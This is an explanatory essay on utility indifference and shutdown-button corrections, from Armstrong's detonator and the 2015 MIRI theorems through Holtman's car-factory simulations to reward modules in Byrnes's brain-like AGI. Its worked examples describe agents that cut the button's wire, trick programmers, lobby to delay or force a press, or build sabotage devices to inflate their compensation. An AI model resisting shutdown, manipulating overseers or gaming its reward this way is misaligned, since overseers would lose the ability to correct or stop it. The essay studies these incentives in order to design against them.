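# Utility indifference and shutdown-button reward corrections in an explicit reward module

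## The shutdown problem and the brain-like agent

Utility indifference is a proposed way of building an artificial agent so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute devised the technique, and in 2015 he and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an analysis of it. The technique applies to agents that have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number so that the agent can pick the action with the highest expected number. Programmers add a compensating amount to the outcomes in which someone presses a shutdown button, so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the press.

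These corrections require a utility function that a programmer can open and change, and today's language models have none. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes a system that would have something close to one, though nobody has built it yet. This "brain-like AGI" is an artificial general intelligence that learns by the same principles as the human brain. Its source code would contain a reward function, which is ordinary code that gives the learning parts of the agent a measure of how well things are going. Programmers could write the compensation there, but nobody appears to have tested whether it would still work.

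### Why an agent resists shutdown

For almost any utility function, an agent can reach higher values if it keeps running than if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown whatever its goal is. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from this problem. Byrnes compares the agent's reasoning to packing a lunch. Someone who suspects that the cafeteria will be closed tomorrow brings a sandwich because she wants to eat, not because of any feelings about cafeterias. Similarly, an agent that plans well treats its programmers' habit of switching off misbehaving systems as a foreseeable obstacle to its goal.

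Suppose a utility function assigns 100 to a finished task and 0 to an unfinished one, and the agent estimates a 30 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button before it finishes. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 70. Cutting the button's wire has an expected utility of 99, if the time it takes lowers utility by 1. An agent that maximizes expected utility would therefore cut the wire, even though no programmer gave it a goal of self-preservation.

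For the same reason, the agent would resist correction of its goals. If it maximizes U and learns that its programmers meant to give it some other function, U*, it has no reason to accept the change, because the change scores badly according to U. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent has an incentive to deceive its programmers about what it is maximizing. Greater intelligence doesn't help, since the agent may already fully understand the mistake.

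In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series on brain-like AGI, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that the incentive to avoid shutdown depends on having preferences about the future state of the world. Preferences about the distant future matter most, because efforts to stay switched on have time to produce benefits by then. Humans have a mix of these and other preferences, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could too. He doubts that a developer could avoid the problem by leaving out long-range preferences, because an agent without them would accomplish little and a less careful company would soon build one that had them.

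The incentive is serious because developers depend on the off switch to fix everything else. Researchers today train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it does the wrong thing, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. This loop works as long as the agent does not plan around it. Byrnes expects it to fail abruptly once agents are good enough at planning in the real world, because a plan that survives intervention by the programmers will then score better than one that doesn't.

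Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of subtracting points for blocking the button or lying about it, because the penalty leaves the original incentive in place. The agent still does better if the programmers hold a false belief, so it has reason to search for unusual ways of influencing them that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, they argue, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. They also consider it inadequate to make the agent unsure of its own utility function. Their example is an agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

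Soares and colleagues want an agent in which the incentive never arises, and they call such an agent corrigible. It tolerates or assists its designers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. It does not manipulate them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves its designers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

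To make the problem small enough for proofs, Soares and colleagues reduce it to three moments. The agent acts once. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent acts a second time, and the story ends. The programmers start with two utility functions: U<sub>N</sub>, which describes the agent's normal work, and U<sub>S</sub>, which favours shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

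1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximizes U<sub>N</sub>.

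A few lines of code can make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. A more capable agent might consider disabling those lines, guarding the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. The bans on preventing a press and on causing one are also hard to satisfy together, because the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown scores lower than continued work and a reason to bring it about if shutdown scores higher. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button might do something alarming so that a human will press it. The requirement about subagents and successors is needed because shutdown could otherwise stop the original program but leave its helpers running.

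Soares and colleagues knew of no function that meets all five requirements. Utility indifference is the candidate that they examine at greatest length.

### Where a programmer could write the correction

The 2015 analysis assumes that the programmers already have U<sub>N</sub>. Soares and colleagues call it a "first stab" at the programmers' own goals, and it is untrusted because it may be flawed. They also assume U<sub>S</sub>, but concede that this is unrealistic because nobody knows how to define a safe shutdown for an agent that is, say, halfway through constructing a building. It is unclear whether such an agent should halt the cranes at once or finish lowering the load.

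The MIRI researchers worked with utility functions because the standard mathematical theory of rational choice defines an agent as something that maximizes expected utility, so a proof about incentives needs a utility function. They did not expect anyone to install their button in a real machine. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a later retrospective in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens the exercise to the textbook problem of a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope. A footnote concedes that real AI systems do not have exposed utility functions that programmers can set as they please. The retrospective also expresses regret about the name "shutdown problem". The researchers wanted an agent that would accept one more piece of information about what it should want, without removing the machinery that receives the information or manipulating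 the people who supply it.

The wider field made a similar assumption for years. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan recalls that researchers used to pretend they could just write the reward function down, as if it "falls from the sky", before they turned to learning it from human feedback.

A trained language model has no explicit reward module where a programmer could write such a correction. Its dispositions lie in billions of numerical weights, which training has adjusted first to predict text and then to score well on feedback. Developers choose the scoring rule, but it plays no part in the model's decisions after training ends. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* distinguishes a trained system's goals from the reward function that trained it: the reward shapes the goals, but they ultimately depend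 on the representations that form inside the network. Researchers can test how such a model behaves when someone tries to shut it down, but they cannot find U<sub>N</sub> in the weights and add a term to it.

### A design with a reward module

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he has since revised repeatedly, Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented" variant of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning from reward by trial and error. It is model-based if the agent also learns to predict the world and uses the predictions to plan, and actor-critic if one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

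Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and nobody knows in full detail how the brain's own version works. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it might be more or less.

Byrnes does think systems of this kind will matter. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with those who expect powerful AI to consist of reinforcement learning agents, closer to MuZero, a 2019 program that plans with a learned model, than to language models. He does not consider language models AGI. His test case in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* is founding a company and growing it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human intervention, which he says today's models fail at "comically". In late 2026, language-model agents write, run and debug software with little supervision, but his test requires years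 of work without anyone setting the next task.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and learns within a lifetime. *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, says it makes up more than 90 percent of the brain, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), an independent summary, gives his rough figure as 96 percent. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has wired it in advance, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, hold that the cortex contains built-in modules and would reject this division. Their objection weakens Byrnes's neuroscience more than his engineering, since a programmer could build a machine with one learned part and one written part even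 if people are not made that way.

The artificial version has four components, which Byrnes lays out in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021).

The **world model** is everything the agent has learned about how things are and what leads to what. The agent builds it by predicting sensory input and updating the model when predictions fail. The result is a large network of concepts, most of which have no human-readable labels.

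The **planner** forms candidate thoughts and plans from those concepts. It uses the world model to predict what would happen and the critic to evaluate whether that would be good.

The **critic** is a learned value function that estimates the future reward from a situation or a plan. It starts with random parameters, which experience then adjusts.

The **reward module** computes the actual reward, and it is the only one of the four whose content the programmers write themselves. Byrnes describes it as a slot in the source code where they can put whatever they want. It might check whether someone is holding down a button on a remote control, check whether the agent has printed the right answers to some math problems, or run camera images through a classifier. Its counterpart in the brain makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

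Byrnes assumes that the three learned components keep learning after the agent is deployed. One commenter on the 2021 post found this implausible, because the field was moving towards systems that do nearly all of their learning before release. Byrnes replies that an agent has to keep learning to pick up a new idea in conversation, discover when it is useful, and still remember it a year later. The disagreement matters because a reward module that no longer drives any learning has lost its main influence on the agent, and editing it would then do about as much as editing a language model's old training score.

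### One decision, from plan to update

A brain-like agent might run a cancer laboratory, with a reward module that outputs a positive number whenever an outside group confirms one of the agent's findings. This evening, the planner's thought of repeating yesterday's test on compound A is replaced by the thought of testing compound B instead. The world model predicts that a robot arm will be free, that the test will involve six hours of waiting, and that there is a fair chance of a clear result.

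The critic receives the new thought as a pattern of active concepts. Similar thoughts have come before reward in the past, so the critic returns a high number, higher than the one for compound A. Byrnes thinks that brains compare plans sequentially, with a thought that scores well persisting and beginning to steer behaviour, and a thought that scores badly being replaced by another. The plan to test compound B persists, and the arm starts pipetting. Later, the outside group confirms the finding, and the reward module outputs its reward.

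Now the critic changes. The learning rule compares what the critic expected with what the agent got, and the difference is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for the agent's previous situation, r is the reward it received, and V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The rule moves V(s) by a small fraction α of the error. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same update in pseudocode for an ordinary actor-critic program: V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

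Suppose the critic's estimate for the evening of the test was 5. The reward is 8, the critic's estimate for the next situation is 2, and γ is 0.9. The prediction error is 8 + 1.8 − 5, or 4.8. With α at 0.1, the critic's estimate for the evening rises from 5 to 5.48, and the planner will rate the next plan of this sort slightly higher. If the reward had been 3.2, the error would have been zero and the estimate would not have changed, even though the agent received a reward.

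Byrnes's own model of the brain departs from this textbook rule. He suspects that the brain's critic predicts the next real reward, whenever it comes, rather than a discounted sum of all future rewards, though he doubts that the difference matters much overall. He also thinks the brain learns faster than the formula suggests. A textbook program moves value back one time step per attempt, which would make a month-long plan almost unlearnable. But a concept such as "getting lunch" is active in the brain on the bus and still active at the first bite, so one good lunch can attach value to the whole plan.

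### The same machinery and the off switch

Byrnes uses an example to show how an agent with this design might respond to reprogramming. The agent wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. The planner proposes letting her reprogram it, and the world model predicts that the agent would then stop working on cancer, making a cure less likely. This thought scores badly, so the agent discards it. The planner then proposes tricking her into leaving the agent as it is. This thought scores well, so the agent keeps it, and the planner begins to fill in the details.

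Soares and colleagues derived this same incentive from a utility function. Here it arises from the critic's learned estimates, in an agent whose programmers never wrote a utility function. The reward module need not contain anything about laptops or shutdown, because the critic has learned to assign high value to progress against cancer and the world model can predict how reprogramming would affect that progress.

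In Byrnes's account of the brain, the steering subsystem makes the final judgment on each thought, and it can overrule the critic when it has evidence of its own, such as pain or the taste of food. While a person climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater, the steering subsystem has no evidence yet that anything good has happened, so it uses the critic's guess. It also has no evidence of its own when the agent considers a plan about next month's shutdown, so the critic's guess determines how good the plan seems.

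The reward module receives whatever signals the programmers connect to it, while the critic receives concepts from the world model. The critic can therefore assign a value to things that no reward code has ever handled. One of Byrnes's examples is the idea of performing surgery on one's own brainstem to alter one's rewards. The agent can also form the idea of being switched off, and the critic can assign a value to it, long before anyone has touched the shutdown button.

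The part of the agent that programmers write is therefore separate from the part that controls its behavior. In the 2015 analysis, the programmers wrote the utility function U and the agent maximized it. In a comment under *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes suggests that the critic plays roughly the role of the utility function, while the reward function resembles "an external entity that swoops in from time to time" and edits it. Programmers can rewrite the reward module at any time, but if the planner follows the critic, it remains to be explained what their edit achieves.

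## How compensation works in a written utility function

Compensation can be calculated exactly for an agent with a written utility function, so that is the best case in which to study the correction's effect before moving it into a reward module.

### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands. Someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest sign that it is turning against humanity. The threat does not prevent the AI from defecting, because it can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. A very intelligent AI would manage this with little extra trouble.

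Now suppose the AI values an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection. It may still defect, but it has no reason to disable the explosives first, because a plan that ignores them is simpler and has fewer ways to fail. The person in the room therefore keeps a working detonator. Indifference keeps this emergency measure usable but does not improve the AI's goals.

The obvious way to create this indifference, giving destruction the same utility as defection, requires programmers to know the utility of defection. Armstrong points out that if they knew it, they would want to set it to zero or minus infinity straight away. The correction has to work on a utility function too complicated for them to follow.

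His answer depends on an event X with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement, which the programmers connect to the explosives. Say that X = 1 sets them off and X = 0 does not. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement, and call this group E. The measurement splits it into E<sub>1</sub>, the worlds where X = 1, and E<sub>0</sub>, the worlds where X = 0. U(E<sub>1</sub>) is the expected utility of E<sub>1</sub> to an AI that is certain of ending up there, and U(E<sub>0</sub>) is the same for E<sub>0</sub>. The new utility function v equals the old function u everywhere except in the worlds of E<sub>1</sub>, where

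v = u − U(E<sub>1</sub>) + U(E<sub>0</sub>)

If the worlds without an explosion have an average utility of 80 and the worlds with one average 5, the correction adds 75 to every world with an explosion. A world that was worth 7 is now worth 82, and one that was worth 3 is now worth 78. Their order is unchanged, but their average has risen to 80.

The proof that v makes the AI indifferent follows the same steps. Subtracting U(E<sub>1</sub>) brings the average utility of the explosion worlds to zero, and adding U(E<sub>0</sub>) makes it equal to the average of the other worlds. The averages stay equal whatever the AI learns before the measurement. Worlds in the same group have identical histories up to that point, so any earlier evidence rules out either the whole group or none of it. The AI therefore makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever the probability of an explosion.

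The compensation is undefined if one of the two results is impossible. U(E<sub>0</sub>) is an average, which the AI calculates by dividing by the probability of E<sub>0</sub>. If the AI can rule out X = 0 in advance, it has to divide zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends a quantum measurement, or perhaps a coin toss in a chaotic environment, whose result the AI cannot predict. A person's decision to press a button is much easier to predict.

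Armstrong also concedes that people probably can't sort all possible worlds into groups with matching histories. The AI would do it much better, but leaving the job to an AI that is also rewriting itself would be dangerous. As a partial remedy, he proves that the balance also holds for coarser groups, so programmers with a rough version of the utility function could check that the two averages match at whatever level of detail they understand.

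Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this approach the first proposed technical solution to any part of corrigibility. The proposal relies on the fact that adding a constant to a utility function does not change an agent's preferences, so programmers can raise or lower the utility of one whole branch of the future without changing the agent's choices within it. The entry concludes that Armstrong posed the problem clearly but did not solve it, because a self-modifying agent with this correction would not keep its shutdown function.

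### Why no fixed payoff works

Soares and colleagues replaced the measurement with a button that people press. In their three-step model, the utility function U gives a number to each combination of the agent's first action a<sub>1</sub>, its observation o of the button, and its final action a<sub>2</sub>. Planning backwards, the agent finds the final action with the highest utility for each first action and observation. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given how likely each observation is after that action. This last step causes the problem, because the agent's first action can change the probability of a press.

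The simplest combined function uses U<sub>N</sub>, the utility function for normal work, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the combined function assigns a fixed utility to shutting down and a lower utility to anything else. After a press, the exact utility of shutting down doesn't affect whether the agent obeys, as long as it is higher than the alternative. It matters before a press, because the agent then compares it with the utility it could get by continuing to work.

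Suppose that continuing has a utility of 100, shutting down has a utility of 0, and someone will press the button with probability 0.1. The agent can block the press, but doing so reduces its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0, or 90. Blocking the press yields 99, so the agent blocks it.

Theorem 1 of the 2015 analysis generalizes this result. Take any action that lowers the probability of a press but costs something according to U<sub>N</sub>. Soares and colleagues prove that there is a threshold below which a shutdown payoff makes the agent prefer that action to leaving the button alone. With c for the cost and d for the reduction in the probability of a press, the threshold is

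(value of continuing − c) − c × (probability of no press if the agent does not interfere) / d

In the example, this is 99 − 1 × 0.9/0.1 = 90. With this payoff, leaving the button alone is worth 90 + 9 = 99, the same as blocking it.

Theorem 2 covers the case where shutdown has too high a utility. If shutdown has a utility of 200, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110. An agent that can force a press by giving up 1 unit of utility gets 199, so it forces one. Raising the utility of shutdown this far to stop the agent from guarding its button gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

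Soares and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem defines manipulation. An agent might spend extra effort making sure that a subagent obeys shutdown commands, and its programmers might then be less inclined to press the button. This takes effort and lowers the probability of a press, but it is exactly what the programmers would want. Some manipulative actions, on the other hand, do not fit this pattern.

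The problem extends beyond agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves similar theorems for a wider class of agents that meet a few seemingly innocuous conditions. Such an agent will try to prevent or cause a press, depending on whether it prefers the button unpressed or pressed. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence a later press. This creates a tradeoff, because patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such arguments need substantial further assumptions to support predictions of existential catastrophe, but a developer might want a dependable off switch for much more ordinary reasons.

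In the example, any payoff from 90 to about 101 makes both blocking and forcing unattractive. The range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by interfering, and when it loses only 0.1, the range runs from 99 to just over 100. Soares and colleagues therefore set the payoff equal to the most utility the agent could obtain if nobody pressed the button, which here is 100.

That number is correct only while the agent's prospects stay the same. Suppose the agent wins a lottery and continuing is now worth 500. With the payoff still at 100, leaving the button alone is worth 460 and blocking it is worth 499, so the agent blocks it. If its prospects instead collapse and continuing is worth only 20, leaving the button alone is worth 28 and forcing a press is worth 99. The programmers may not know the right number when they build the agent, and even if they do, it will not stay right for long.

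### Compensation that follows the agent's prospects

Utility indifference replaces the fixed payoff with one that depends on what the agent has done. Soares and colleagues let U equal U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, U equals U<sub>S</sub>, the utility function for shutting down, plus an amount f(a<sub>1</sub>):

f(a<sub>1</sub>) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a<sub>1</sub>]

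E is the expected value. The first term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent could have expected after this action if nobody had pressed the button, which removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects from U<sub>S</sub> after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

In the example, leaving the button alone has an expected normal utility of 100 without a press. If U<sub>S</sub> assigns 0 to shutting down, the compensation is 100. If the programmers carelessly wrote 200 into U<sub>S</sub>, the compensation is −100. The agent gets 100 in a pressed world either way, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100, or 100. Blocking the press lowers utility by 1 in both cases and is worth only 99, so the agent leaves the button alone.

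The table compares the options under each rule, with each form of interference costing 1 and all but certain to work.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block a press | Force a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 90 | 99 | −1 |
| Fixed at 95 | 99.5 | 99 | 94 |
| Fixed at 200 | 110 | 99 | 199 |
| With compensation | 100 | 99 | 99 |

The definition of f is not circular, even though it refers to the agent's final action, which depends on U, which contains f. The value of f depends only on the first action, so f is a constant by the time the agent sees the press. If U<sub>S</sub> gives 0 for shutting down and −10 for carrying on, compensation of 100 turns these into 100 and 90, and shutting down is still better by 10. The programmers can therefore work out the agent's final action from U<sub>S</sub> alone and then calculate f. Theorem 3 is the same observation: once the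 agent sees a press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U<sub>S</sub>. This meets the requirement that it should shut down when told to.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. After a press, the subtracted term cancels the expected value of U<sub>S</sub>, leaving only the bonus. The expected utility of an action is then E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a<sub>1</sub>] whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. The agent will not give up any amount of U<sub>N</sub>, however small, just to change that probability.

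By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as an agent with the utility function U<sub>N</sub> would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to maximize U<sub>N</sub>. This roughly meets the programmers' requirement that the agent do its normal work in all other respects.

The proofs cover a single round of acting, observing and acting again. An agent that makes many decisions needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history it might reach. Soares and colleagues mention this complication in a footnote but do not pursue it.

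### The car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), which dates from 2019, considers an agent that makes many decisions. It includes a simulation in which an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby the public, or do nothing.

People in this small world prefer petrol cars at first, but they gradually discover the disadvantages. If the agent does not interfere, they press a button at the end of step 6 to stop petrol production. A petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over the life of the factory, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Lobbying moves the press earlier or later, and Holtman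 varied the size of this effect between runs.

The agent does not learn in this simulation. It predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of its world, so its actions reflect its incentives rather than mistakes.

An agent without compensation switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button. But a step of production is worth 20 before the press and only 10 after it, while lobbying means giving up one petrol car per step, so an agent with any lobbying power lobbies to delay the press. In the runs where a single act of lobbying can shift the press by one and a half steps or more, people never press the button during the factory's life.

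Holtman then tried to remove the incentive by changing the reward for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 or less, and for an earlier one when it was 2.5 or more. It stopped lobbying at 2.0, where an electric car after the press earns as much as a petrol car before it. These runs reproduce Theorems 1 and 2 in an agent that acts many times. A fixed reward has the same weakness here, because the programmers have to find the exact value before they start the agent. If people instead choose the value when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about it.

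Holtman credits Armstrong with the way around this, which is to have the agent compute the balance itself at the moment of the press. The correction is

f<sub>c</sub> = V<sub>N</sub> − V<sub>S</sub>

V<sub>N</sub> is the total discounted reward the agent could still earn under its normal reward function, starting from the state of the world when people press the button. V<sub>S</sub> is the total discounted reward it could earn from that same state under the reward function that applies after a press. The agent receives f<sub>c</sub> once, in the step after the press.

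With 19 steps left, building ten petrol cars per step would earn about 173 after discounting, and building ten electric cars about 86.5. The correction is the difference, about 86.5, so the agent is exactly as well off as if it could have gone on building petrol cars at the old rate, and it gains nothing by postponing the press. Holtman ran the corrected agent with five levels of lobbying power, from 0.2 to 5.0 steps per action, and it behaved identically each time. It built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars, without lobbying in either direction.

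The 2015 formula did worse in the same factory. It starts from the moment before the press and uses the expected utility conditional on no press following. The simulated agent is certain that a press will follow, so the condition has zero probability and the calculation requires dividing by zero, as Armstrong had warned. Holtman set the simulator to substitute zero whenever this happened, and the agent went back to lobbying for delay.

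Dropping the condition removes the division by zero but causes another problem. This version of the formula values the agent's last action before the press under both reward functions. If that action was lobbying, it also produced nine petrol cars, worth 18 under the normal function and −18 under the other. The difference adds an unearned bonus of 36 to the compensation. Since later rewards count for less, an agent with enough lobbying power tries to bring the press forward to collect the bonus sooner. Holtman's correction avoids both faults by ignoring everything before the press.

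The corrected agent is exactly indifferent, so a small side benefit can still change its choice. In another set of runs, the agent could press or disable its own button in the third step, which could slightly change that step's output. It left the button alone when pressing or disabling it would lower production by one percent, had no preference when production would stay the same, and pressed or disabled the button when that would raise production by one percent.

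Holtman concludes that engineers have to ensure that interfering with the button takes a lot of resources. One suggestion is an operations center that keeps sending the agent signed messages permitting it to continue. If the messages stop, the agent treats that as a button press. To disable such a button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, and either would use up resources that it could otherwise spend on building cars.

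### What the proofs establish

Holtman proves that an agent with this correction and some additional measures meets the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, plus a sixth about keeping the equipment needed for shutdown working. The proofs apply to many possible worlds but not all, and meeting some of the requirements depends on physical safeguards like the signed messages.

Critics responded online that an agent can have a formal property of this kind without being corrigible. The proofs show that an agent will be indifferent to a button if its designers can already identify the event "someone presses the button" in its model of the world. The critics doubted that anyone knows how to identify that event reliably for a very capable agent. A signal that reads 0 or 1 does not distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. They also used "corrigible" more broadly, to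 describe an agent that recognizes it may be flawed in ways it cannot repair and therefore defers to people. They thought indifference to a button might be necessary for that but would not be enough.

Holtman largely agreed with this description and denied having promised more. In the proofs, "corrigible" is shorthand for a list of properties, mostly from the 2015 analysis, that hold under stated conditions. Holtman deliberately had any press stop the agent, even one caused by a rock, because he did not trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every emergency and considered an accidental shutdown the smaller risk. Engineers already build systems that recognize simple signals such as stop buttons, and Holtman presented the correction as one of several safety layers, which lowers the risk without eliminating it.

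The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about where it applies. The critics are right that if the agent has to find the button in a model it learned itself, the proofs assume the hardest step is already done. Holtman's answer works best when the button is wired into code the programmers wrote. Even then, the guarantee covers only the incentive to influence the button's signal. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all six requirements and still lobby people for other reasons.

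An earlier approach to interruptible agents works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sees a similar issue in Holtman's correction. Holtman's model includes the agent's reward function as part of the world, but the first proof requires the rest of the world to behave the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

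Without that assumption, the agent finds a loophole. It builds a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent running only on the post-press reward function. The real agent never sets the device off, because it still has the combined function. But V<sub>S</sub> is calculated for a hypothetical agent that would set it off, so V<sub>S</sub> falls and the compensation rises. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an early press to collect the compensation. Holtman revised the correction to close this loophole. The revised proof still requires that the agent be able to protect its reward function from change, a requirement Holtman thinks is unavoidable in some form.

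### Acting as if nobody will press the button

The compensation makes the probability of a button press irrelevant to every decision the agent makes. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one, but it also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown it expects.

Suppose an agent can start a long project, worth 100 if it finishes, or a short one, worth 60, which it can complete before anyone could reach the button. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to a press interrupting the long project. Someone who cared only about finished work would choose the short project, since the long one has an expected value of 10. The compensated agent chooses the long project, even though this will probably leave its programmers with nothing, because its utility function assigns 100 to that choice whether the project finishes or a press interrupts it.

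An agent with this correction ordinarily plans as if nobody will press the button, but it does not falsely believe this. Holtman warns that attributing that belief to the agent is only approximately correct. The simulated agent predicts the exact step of the press, and in some unusual cases the prediction affects its actions. Because it ordinarily plans as if no press were coming, the agent will not spend resources to keep its subagents responsive to the button, and it can benefit from arranging a press after bad news.

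Holtman's factory shows the drawback. In one set of runs, the agent could pause petrol production for a step to upgrade its electric line, which normally builds ten cars per step. Although it correctly predicted that it would soon build only electric cars, it turned down upgrades to 15 and 20 cars. It accepted an upgrade to 25, the smallest offered that would earn more than ten petrol cars if the button were never pressed. In other runs, the agent could pause production to double the output of its petrol line. It did so even in step 6, immediately before the button press, and never built a car on the improved line.

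## Writing the compensation into the reward module

A utility function scores a complete outcome, whereas a reward module outputs a number at every step, and at any moment the agent can gain only the rewards still to come. To move the compensation into a reward module, a programmer therefore has to replace each expected utility in the formula with an expected future reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) did this for reinforcement learning agents in general in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*.

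### The compensation as a reward

Their agent follows policy π (a rule for choosing actions) under reward function R until time t, and policy π′ under reward function R′ afterwards. Just after the change, it receives one extra reward:

C = W(π, R) − W(π′, R′)

W is the agent's estimate of future reward, given everything that has happened so far. The two terms serve the same purposes as the bonus and the subtraction in the 2015 formula. For a shutdown button, R is the reward for normal work and R′ is the reward for shutting down. Holtman's later correction, V<sub>N</sub> − V<sub>S</sub>, has the same form.

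Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the rule with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half of the visitors are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times out of three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification, and a human checks one visitor in a hundred and fines it 1 for a wrong decision. Going by looks earns the robot about 0.50 per visitor. It gives everyone a wristband instead, which earns 0.99 because it can then sell more drinks.

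The correction, applied between the door and the bar, cancels the expected income from drinks, so only the fines at the door affect the robot's choice there. The fines average 1/300 per visitor if the robot judges visitors by their looks and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. It therefore judges by looks, and afterwards it still serves anyone wearing a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the general result that an agent maximizing expected reward acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

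Their proofs assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. If it doesn't, they write, the calculation should use the agent's own model of the world, because the correction has to balance the two prospects as the agent sees them. A brain-like agent gets its estimates of future reward from the critic, not from a single formula.

### One press

The critic has to supply both terms. The first is the value of continuing to work, which the module has to read just before the press registers, because a moment later the critic would be evaluating a situation in which the agent is about to stop.

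The second term is zero if pressing the button ends the run and no reward follows. It is harder to obtain if shutting down takes time and the module rewards steps such as emptying the robot arm. The training data for a critic trained only on normal work doesn't include those rewards, so the programmers would need a second critic, or shutdown drills to train the first.

Nobody appears to have published this calculation for a brain-like agent, but it follows from the critic's learning rule. Suppose the agent is running its cancer laboratory, the critic's estimate is 100, and the discount factor is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. A programmer presses the button, and a wire from the button sets a flag in the reward module. If the module pays nothing, the prediction error is

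δ = 0 + 0 − 100 = −100

With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's estimate for the situation before the press falls from 100 to 90. The planner then rates plans lower if they lead back to such a situation, such as one where the programmer is standing beside the button.

If the module pays the compensation, it reads 100 from the critic, subtracts 0 for the time after shutdown, and outputs a reward of 100:

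δ = 100 + 0 − 100 = 0

The estimate stays at 100, and the agent develops no aversion to the programmer or the button. If an orderly shutdown carried a reward of 5, the module would add 95, and the error would again be zero.

The agent has to keep running briefly after the button press so that the learning rule can process the compensation. If the button cut the power instantly, the critic would remain unchanged with or without compensation.

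### When the critic is wrong

Now suppose the critic's estimate is 120, although continuing would bring only 100. When the button is pressed, the module gives a reward of 120, so the prediction error is 120 − 120 = 0. An uninterrupted run would have produced prediction errors totaling −20, which would have lowered the estimate. Pressing the button prevents this correction, and the agent receives the mistaken estimate as actual reward.

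Being shut down is now worth 20 more than continuing. The agent can discover this by experience, if it learns that button presses yield more reward than finished projects. It might also discover this by planning: if the world model predicts that tomorrow's test will fail while the critic still assigns a high value to tonight's situation, a plan to get the button pressed tonight would score higher than a plan to continue.

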